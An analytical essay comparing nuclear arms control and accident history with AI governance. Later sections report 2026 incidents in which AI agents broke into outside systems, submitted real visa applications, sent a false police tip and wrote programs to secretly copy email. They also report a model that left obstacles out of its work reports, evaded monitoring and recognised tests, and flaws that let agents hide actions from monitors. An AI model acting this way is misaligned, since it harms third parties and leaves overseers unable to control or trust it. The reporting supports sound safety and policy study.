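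A deeper difficulty was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed enough to frighten the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. They think clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control.

Zaidi and Dafoe's own paper gives some reasons to doubt this judgement. They say that the basic strategic problems helped to produce the confusion and the weak political support. If so, solving those problems might have changed a good deal. Satellites eased one such problem after 1960 by letting each superpower count the other's missiles without sending anyone across the border, and the first treaty limits on those missiles followed in 1972. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that they are studying a single case, in which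 one large shock might have led to a different outcome.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice. Stalin might have become less suspicious if his allies had told him about the bomb, even though his spies already had. He would probably still have built his own, as he did after the United States offered to negotiate. The failure of a plan to abolish the bomb in the summer of 1946 therefore seems "overdetermined". That description is less convincing for smaller agreements, such as a limit on the number of bombs, because neither government proposed one.

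### The International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in December 1953, but proposed a much smaller job for it. He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a UN body, which would distribute it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. It never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described, and it owned none of the world's dangerous plants. Its main tasks were to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not use this help to make weapons.

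The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave the agency much more to inspect. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear work. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had already tested bombs (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though they could keep their weapons in the meantime. Unlike the Baruch and Gromyko plans, which were meant to end the American monopoly, the treaty accepted the existing nuclear powers and was meant to limit their number.

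Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts only ten states that have not committed by treaty to forgo nuclear weapons, including the five official nuclear powers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number down, and American protection and pressure also persuaded countries such as West Germany and South Korea not to acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

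### Counting nuclear material

The IAEA's basic method is similar to an audit. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. For each plant, inspectors then calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find only 102 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb.

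Measurement errors limit this method. A large plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its measurements were uncertain by 1%, a loss of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could be mistaken for measurement error. Inspectors therefore also seal containers, install cameras and check that the plant's layout matches its declared design.

Accounting also cannot detect plants that a government has not declared. Iraq was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. Part of its secret weapons programme, which came to light after the 1991 Gulf War, was in buildings on a site that the IAEA had been visiting. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this shock led governments to strengthen the system greatly.

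Their main response was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an optional extra agreement. Countries that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors can wipe dust from surfaces and analyse it, because a few particles may show that someone has enriched uranium nearby. They also depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies that the IAEA lacks.

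### How the superpowers checked each other

The first US-Soviet agreements to limit long-range missiles and missile defences, signed in 1972, relied on satellites and other intelligence for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Large-scale on-site inspection began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev dropped much of the old Soviet objection to it. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under that treaty, and each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones.

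New START, which took effect in 2011, let each side pick a missile at one of the other's bases and count the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. This partly solved the problem of 1946, which was how each side could reassure the other without revealing everything.

Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems for preventing the spread of weapons, limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and detecting nuclear tests. But few serious attempts at cheating are known, and the record would not include violations that nobody detected. Detection also does not guarantee compliance. The United States caught Russia developing a missile that the 1987 treaty banned, but Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended in 2019.

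### After New START

The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restart inspections.

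The two countries can still watch each other with satellites, as they did in 1972. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile, so either side could add warheads from storage without the other knowing for certain. A new agreement would be harder to design because China is enlarging its arsenal and has never accepted limits on it. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders addressed nuclear risk reduction. That term usually covers warnings and communication between governments, which can help in a crisis but do not limit weapons.

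The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, and the IAEA still carries out inspections. These inspections mainly cover countries without nuclear weapons, so they do not replace limits on the largest arsenals.

### Are chips like uranium?

Most proposals to verify an AI agreement concentrate on chips, because they are the most countable thing that developers need.

| | Material for bombs | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
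|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Sometimes, from radiation, dust or large plants | Large data centres are visible, but single chips are easy to hide | Hardly at all |
| Who can supply it? | A small number of countries | A few companies | Anyone with a copy |
| How much does it take? | A few kilograms of plutonium | Usually many thousands of chips, for months | One copy |
| Can people copy it? | No | Only with very advanced factories | Yes, at almost no cost |

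AI chips look easier to control than uranium in some ways. An advanced training run needs a huge data centre, which satellites can photograph. Uranium ore is common, but TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can supply. This advantage may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was buying few of the Nvidia H200 chips available to it while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also thought that China was probably many years behind, though he was defending American export limits at the time.

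People can also use chips remotely. The same article reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power. An inspector who counted every chip in China would miss any that Chinese organisations rented abroad. Even in a data centre open to inspection, an inspector could not tell from a count whether the chips were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

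The greatest difference is that AI models can be copied. The IAEA's calculation works because plutonium taken from one place is then missing from it, whereas a spy can copy a model's weights and leave the original intact. Chip inspections might therefore help enforce a limit on training new models, but they could do little to recover a model that had already spread. Someone with stolen weights would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than it took to train it.

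### Baker's case for verification

Baker studies rules on training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, such as a rule to stop training a model once its hacking ability reaches an agreed level. He draws on work by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, who proposed that chips occasionally save a coded fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the fingerprints matched the training it had declared. Ideally, the inspectors would never see the model itself.

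Governments and companies would worry about spying, cost and the lack of legal precedents. Baker compares each of these difficulties with one that nuclear inspectors overcame. Nearly all countries disclosed where their civilian nuclear plants were, and the superpowers even shared the locations of missile bases, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be possible. He roughly estimates that inspecting them would cost no more than countries already accepted for nuclear inspections, if the rules covered only very large training runs. He concludes that the foreseeable problems could become manageable once engineers have developed private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and governments have set up a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly.

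This is only partly encouraging. Baker counts a difficulty as manageable if any nuclear inspection system overcame one at least as great, but an AI treaty might have to overcome all of them at once, which no single nuclear treaty had to do. His argument also depends on chip technology that still needed research when he wrote, and on people being unable to evade the rules by using ordinary computer chips. He acknowledges that governments were likely to accept a smaller burden from checks on AI than from checks on nuclear weapons, because they cared less about the danger.

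### An "IAEA for AI"?

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The agency would inspect AI projects above a certain size or level of ability, require audits and restrict how companies used their systems. António Guterres spoke favourably of the idea the next month. Some researchers have proposed a single multinational laboratory with the exclusive right to build the most advanced models, which is closer to the authority that Oppenheimer and his colleagues designed in 1946.

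One objection is that the IAEA's power comes largely from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect 13 years after the agency opened. An AI agency without a similar treaty could inspect only those who invited it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the strongest countries exempt their own weapons and place most of the burden on others, while an AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the United States and China, where the leading developers are. It would also have less to offer in return. Many countries joined the nuclear system partly to get reactors and training, but they can already buy AI services or download models.

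Supporters of an AI agency can fairly reply that the IAEA also started small. At first it inspected little more than research reactors. Governments widened its powers as they gained experience, and after the embarrassing discovery that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons program. An AI agency could begin by agreeing on tests and collecting reports of accidents. But AI may change faster than governments can agree to expand the agency's powers.

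### The US-China talks

Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the first round of AI talks in September 2026, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. During President Xi's state visit to Washington that month, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, printed together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

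The channel could be useful because AI agents have already broken into computer systems without orders. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. The two governments have to agree on what counts as an incident before they can use the channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would also need to make its own companies report serious incidents. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to Chinese state television, said the next round of talks should aim for shared definitions of major risks, deadlines for reporting them and consequences for failing to report.

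Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers more operations but is vaguer.

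The two governments scheduled another round of AI talks for 27 November. They had already agreed to keep talking, to set up an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, to keep people involved in military decisions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

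These talks require much less of either side than the plans of 1946 did, so they are more likely to produce something. An incident channel does not require a rival to open its laboratories. The promise about military decisions would be harder to verify. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how it would work. An inspector can count warheads even when they are covered, but it is much harder to tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a computer recommended. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington institute, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. If they did, their government could break the promise without intending to.

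## Do accidents and near misses change policy?

Some accidents and near misses have changed policy quickly. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and American power companies began sharing reports of their mistakes within months of the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979. Los Alamos was slower to change. After an experiment killed a physicist there in 1945, his colleagues kept doing the same kind of experiment by hand until it killed another. After the AI incidents of 2026, companies paused some training for days or weeks, but in December most new government measures were still voluntary or only proposed.

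### Two deaths from the same core

A lump of plutonium too small to explode can still sustain a chain reaction if the material around it reflects enough escaping neutrons back in. Physicists at Los Alamos studied this by placing reflectors around a 6.2-kilogram core by hand, stopping just before the reaction could sustain itself. On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian dropped a heavy block onto the core. He knocked it away but had already received a fatal dose of radiation, and he died 25 days later.

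The laboratory reviewed its rules and discussed remote-controlled equipment, but the physicists went on working by hand. On 21 May 1946 Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using a screwdriver to hold up one side of a metal shell. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin died nine days later. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists "hand stacking reflector" as the cause of both accidents.

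Los Alamos then stopped the experiments. When they resumed, about a quarter of a mile separated the scientists from the plutonium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*. The New Yorker's *The Demon Core and the Strange Death of Louis Slotin* (2016) reports that Enrico Fermi had warned Slotin he would be "dead within a year" if he continued the experiments. It attributes the earlier risk-taking to the urgency of the war, but that poorly explains Slotin's accident, which happened more than eight months after the war ended.

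According to the Linda Hall Library, a science library in Missouri, secrecy kept Daghlian's story from outsiders for a long time, and nobody else has died from such an experiment at Los Alamos. But the new precautions did not protect everyone who handled plutonium there. In December 1958, a chain reaction in a tank at the laboratory's plutonium-processing plant gave Cecil Kelley a fatal dose of radiation.

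### The Cuban crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy told the public on 22 October and ordered a naval blockade. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and one of Khrushchev's most important letters took nearly half a day. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline, which opened that August as a teleprinter link. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had suggested such a link before the crisis, so officials could draw on an existing idea.

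One of the most dangerous moments of the Cuban missile crisis could not influence American policy because American leaders did not know about it. On 27 October 1962, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface and did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In an account published in 2002, a crew member said that the captain had ordered the torpedo readied and that another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had helped calm him. Other veterans dispute parts of this account.

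On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban crisis only partly explains the treaty. The Castle Bravo test had made fallout an international issue in 1954. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated in about 60 cities. The three governments had been negotiating since 1958 but could not agree on inspections to detect underground tests.

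In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain offered a test ban treaty that exempted underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet government refused it, then accepted much the same terms the following summer. Protest had made open-air tests politically damaging, and the crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger reason to reach an agreement. Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China probably also made an agreement with the West more attractive to him. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop weapons development. The United States continued testing underground and carried out most of its nuclear tests after 1963.

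### One false alarm in public and one in secret

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Newspapers reported the alarm almost immediately, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter a worried letter.

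The air force moved such testing to a separate site. This repair dealt with stray training data but not with the system's general weakness in catching false messages, so in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms. The Senate then investigated, and engineers added better error checks.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few and reported a false alarm, although he could not be sure. Investigators concluded that sunlight on high clouds had registered as rocket flames. The Soviet military tried to correct the fault but kept the incident secret until the 1990s. American planners therefore could not take it into account when the United States began deploying missiles in West Germany in November 1983. Those missiles would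 have given Soviet officers even less time to check a warning.

### Three Mile Island and the warning before it

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the fuel melted, though little radioactivity reached the public.

A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and the operators there had also cut the emergency water. They recovered in time, partly because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. In February 1978 an engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned that operators needed clearer instructions. The company had still not sent those instructions when the accident happened in Pennsylvania.

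A presidential commission criticised this failure to pass on what people in the industry already knew. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams inspect plants, rate them and circulate reports of incidents, so that operators in Pennsylvania can learn of a mistake in Ohio. The companies had a selfish reason to cooperate, because another serious accident at one plant might have closed them all. The institute keeps its ratings from the public, which encourages candour but prevents outsiders from judging the results. It cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can.

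### When a warning leads to change

| Event | Who learned of it, and when | Was a remedy at hand? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daghlian's accident, 1945 | The laboratory, at once | Yes, remote handling | Rules reviewed, but work by hand continued |
| Slotin's accident, 1946 | The laboratory, at once | Yes, remote handling | Work by hand ended |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Both governments and the public, within days | Yes, a hotline and a draft test ban | Both adopted in 1963 |
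| Davis-Besse, 1977 | The operator, designer and regulator, within days | Yes, new instructions | Too little to prevent the next accident |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | The public, the same day | Yes, sharing reports and better training | New industry body and stricter regulation |
| American false alarm, 1979 | The public, almost at once | Partly | Separate test site, then better checks after two more alarms |
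| Soviet false alarm, 1983 | The Soviet military at once, the public in the 1990s | Partly | Repairs made in secret |

Policy changed most readily when outsiders could see what had happened and who was responsible, a remedy was available, and some institution had the power to apply it. After anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk, outsiders could not see what had happened or who was responsible for years, because the Soviet government blamed the outbreak on bad meat. After Castle Bravo, it was clear whose bomb had caused the fallout, but the governments that could stop testing took nine years to agree on a remedy.

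Daghlian's death does not fit this pattern well. The people who ran the laboratory knew what had happened, had discussed a safer method and could have ordered it. They may have blamed the accident on one man's slip, an explanation that became harder to believe after a second accident killed a more experienced physicist. Nobody outside the laboratory knew enough to press for a change. The nuclear industry also failed to act on the Davis-Besse warning, so it seems that specialists who know about a danger may need outside pressure to act on it.

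The table covers a few famous cases, chosen partly because people still write about them. Near misses that led to quiet, successful fixes are harder to find, so the table may exaggerate how often policy changes only after a disaster.

Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* is more pessimistic. It argues that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety, because nuclear accidents happened even though states controlled the technology. But the Los Alamos accidents happened under weak rules, with no independent regulator in 1945 or 1946, so they are poor evidence that strong rules would fail. The deaths from these experiments also ended once the laboratory changed its methods.

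### How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

Hugging Face detected and stopped a July attack by OpenAI's test agents without OpenAI's help, according to KQED. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* says that Hugging Face announced an attack by autonomous software on 16 July and that OpenAI revealed some days later that its models were responsible.

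The attack apparently prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the company reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic announced the cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so some of the activity went unnoticed, or at least undisclosed, for about three months.

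In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and to three other systems. *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* (UA.News) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that OpenAI sent the notice to a general public email address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy consequences minor and said there was no sign that the agent had obtained citizens' personal data. OpenAI later apologised for waiting to finish its own investigation before telling the government.

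Some incidents did not involve hacking. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

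Journalists revealed other cases. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months, probably counting from when it learned of the breaches, because the test took place in May. At Meta, staff complained in more than two dozen internal posts that the company's Muse assistant had acted without being asked, and one post said the assistant had read private messages. Reuters saw the posts, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. Meta called the cases isolated. They differ from the Google case because they involved a product reading an employee's messages, not a test agent breaking into another company.

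| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 16 July | The victim detected it |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 30 July | The company searched old test runs |
| Australian Medicare agency (OpenAI) | June | 23 September | The company found it and told the government |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | October | The company reported it |
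| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | October | The company found it and told the police |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack within days because the victim happened to be a technology company watching its systems closely. The public learned of the other cases in the table about two to five months after the earliest known activity. Even the companies often did not know what their agents had done.

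### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. This pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

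Before resuming frontier AI training on 1 October, OpenAI cut off the models' internet access and set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company said it had fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses during an earlier review. One of these weaknesses could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

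OpenAI also shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it was not good enough at staying within the limits users set. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as the previous public model, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. The new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading one kind of monitoring in some tests. These results compare it with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model, so they can't show whether the delay fixed the original fault.

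The pauses had ended by December, but some precautions remained. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), relaying an Axios report of 24 November, says that OpenAI had introduced safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve safety. Staff at both companies were still arguing over whether to release, or even train, the next models. Portfolio cautions that much of this comes from anonymous sources, with no measurements that outsiders could check.

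### Rules that followed

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. A week later three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling them, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). According to Hoefer, the agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. They defined a near miss as an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it, and they set up channels for reporting both.

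On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed something close to a near miss. One of its agents had written programs to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear power industry lacked a reliable way to share reports of such events.

No US federal law clearly requires such reports. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the legal definition, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois will set a shorter usual limit of 72 hours in 2027 but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta say that none of the known breakouts has clearly met it.

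In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the July attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future attacks may not be. Fischer and Presta think it arguably fell outside the definition, because it caused no injury, serious property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. They also say the EU's AI Office opened an investigation. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports only that the European Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, and that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said a formal investigation was possible. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

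Australia promised the most. On 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and said it would create an AI safety regulator. One recommendation was only to consider compulsory incident reporting, so the government has not yet committed to a law requiring it. California published its own recommendations for safety legislation on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The day before, the state had cited the July attack in a legal complaint against OpenAI. Democrats preparing to take over Congress promised to investigate AI companies, but Lau and colleagues found it unclear what form the investigations would take.

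The response was quick partly because the July attack was visible and OpenAI accepted responsibility for it. Companies could also address part of the problem quickly by cutting off internet access and watching their agents more closely. Nobody has an equally quick way to train a model that reliably won't misbehave when a task is hard. Companies could act at once, while most governments first had to change their laws. This helps explain why isolation and monitoring improved within weeks but binding rules did not.

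GovAI recommends compulsory reporting of near misses, independent investigations of serious cases and some legal protection for companies that report early. The legal protection is the most contentious proposal. Hoefer notes that a candid report is also useful to anyone suing the company, and several states are already suing OpenAI. The nuclear industry reduced a similar problem by keeping its reports confidential, but AI companies would be asking to be trusted with confidential reporting after several of them were slow to tell the people affected by incidents.

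### Were they only test errors?

In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, gave the calmer view of the July attack. He thought the agent had cheated, not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Several facts support him. The known harm was small, OpenAI had told its models to find security flaws, and Anthropic blamed its three breaches on test environments mistakenly connected to the internet.

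The computer scientist Stuart Russell sees "significant loss of control events" that could easily spread to financial markets. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people would acknowledge the implications, though its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI has moved towards this view. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that the models had resorted to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks.

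A faulty test environment explains how the agents reached the internet but not why they carried on once there. Woodward's explanation is also harder to apply to the cases that became public after he spoke. The model with the visa form moved from a practice page to a real government one, even though nobody had asked it to attack anything. That is evidence of a general tendency to go beyond the task, but not of any wish to escape or do harm.

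Companies searched much harder for incidents after July, so the growing list does not prove that the danger is growing either. Anthropic's three breaches in 140,000 runs come to about one in 47,000, but most of those runs may not have offered the model a way out, so the rate is a poor measure of how a model behaves when it has one. Developers could learn more by putting successive models in a sealed environment with the same exploitable mistakes and publishing how often each model uses them. Such tests would become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

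## Where does the comparison with AI break down?

Nuclear history is a poor guide to tracking AI models, which people can copy, or to guarding systems that can act without orders. It is more useful for understanding how governments, companies and scientists behave when they fear a rival or stand to profit from a dangerous technology. The biological cases help more with tracking, since germs can also multiply.

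### A product that private companies sell

In his October 2026 column, Tooze argues that the main difference is who pays and who decides. AI grew out of Silicon Valley's search and advertising businesses, not a government programme. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street. The people in charge are business leaders with large conflicts of interest. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, thinks it is too late for any government to monopolise AI, because the main developers, their patents and their money are private (*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, 2024). An article in the South China Morning Post calls the US government a "mere tenant" in the Genesis Mission.

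Private companies also helped build the bomb. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. But the government owned the plant and was its only customer, and in 1946 Congress barred private ownership of plutonium and enriched uranium. A government could in principle take over AI companies too, though it would have to deal with their shareholders and a very large number of customers.

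Other critics, including Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*, stress that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. They would rather make society better at withstanding misuse than try to stop AI from spreading.

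These objections are strong arguments against a complete ban, a government monopoly or a single presidential order like Nixon's in 1969. They weaken the lessons about conflicts of interest much less, since commercial pressure made the Atomic Energy Commission's double role as promoter and regulator harder. Slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because some dangers do not depend on it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing.

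Tooze adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not humanity, and that the danger people now discuss in Silicon Valley resembles the hydrogen bomb of the 1950s. He is right about the bombs, but the comparison still holds if it is made with the hydrogen bomb instead. In 1949 Oppenheimer's committee was judging a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build and whose power had no obvious limit. Its position was closer to that of people who worry about superintelligence.

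### Uranium cannot be copied

The ease of copying model weights is only a partial break with nuclear history, because Soviet spies copied bomb designs too. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make its own plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product.

The US government has tried to control the spread of software before. In the early 1990s its export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years without charging him, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the controls.

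That case fits AI models with published weights better than it fits the most advanced commercial ones. Zimmermann wanted people to copy his program. AI Frontiers argues that companies have to make their models widely available to earn a profit, but many do so by selling access to models that stay on their own computers. They also want to keep the weights from competitors, which gives them a reason to guard against spies.

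Because AI models can be copied, inspectors cannot account for existing ones as they do for nuclear material. Copying also makes delay more harmful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 25 years after the first bomb test, when bomb material was still scarce enough for inspections to help. The lessons about spying still apply, and so do some about controlling chips. Even a former nuclear war planner who defends the comparison in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) accepts that treaties cannot depend on inspecting every line of code. He would focus on computing power, military deployment and forbidden missions.

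### There has been no AI Hiroshima

In September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* published a critique of the nuclear comparison, which Minval Politika carried in Russian. It argues that the danger from AI is still abstract to most people. The incidents of 2026 alarmed officials, but they did little large-scale damage and had little to do with daily life, so they are unlikely to sustain public pressure for years. Zaidi and Dafoe had warned in 2021 that a future technology might not cause visible harm before governments had to decide how to control it.

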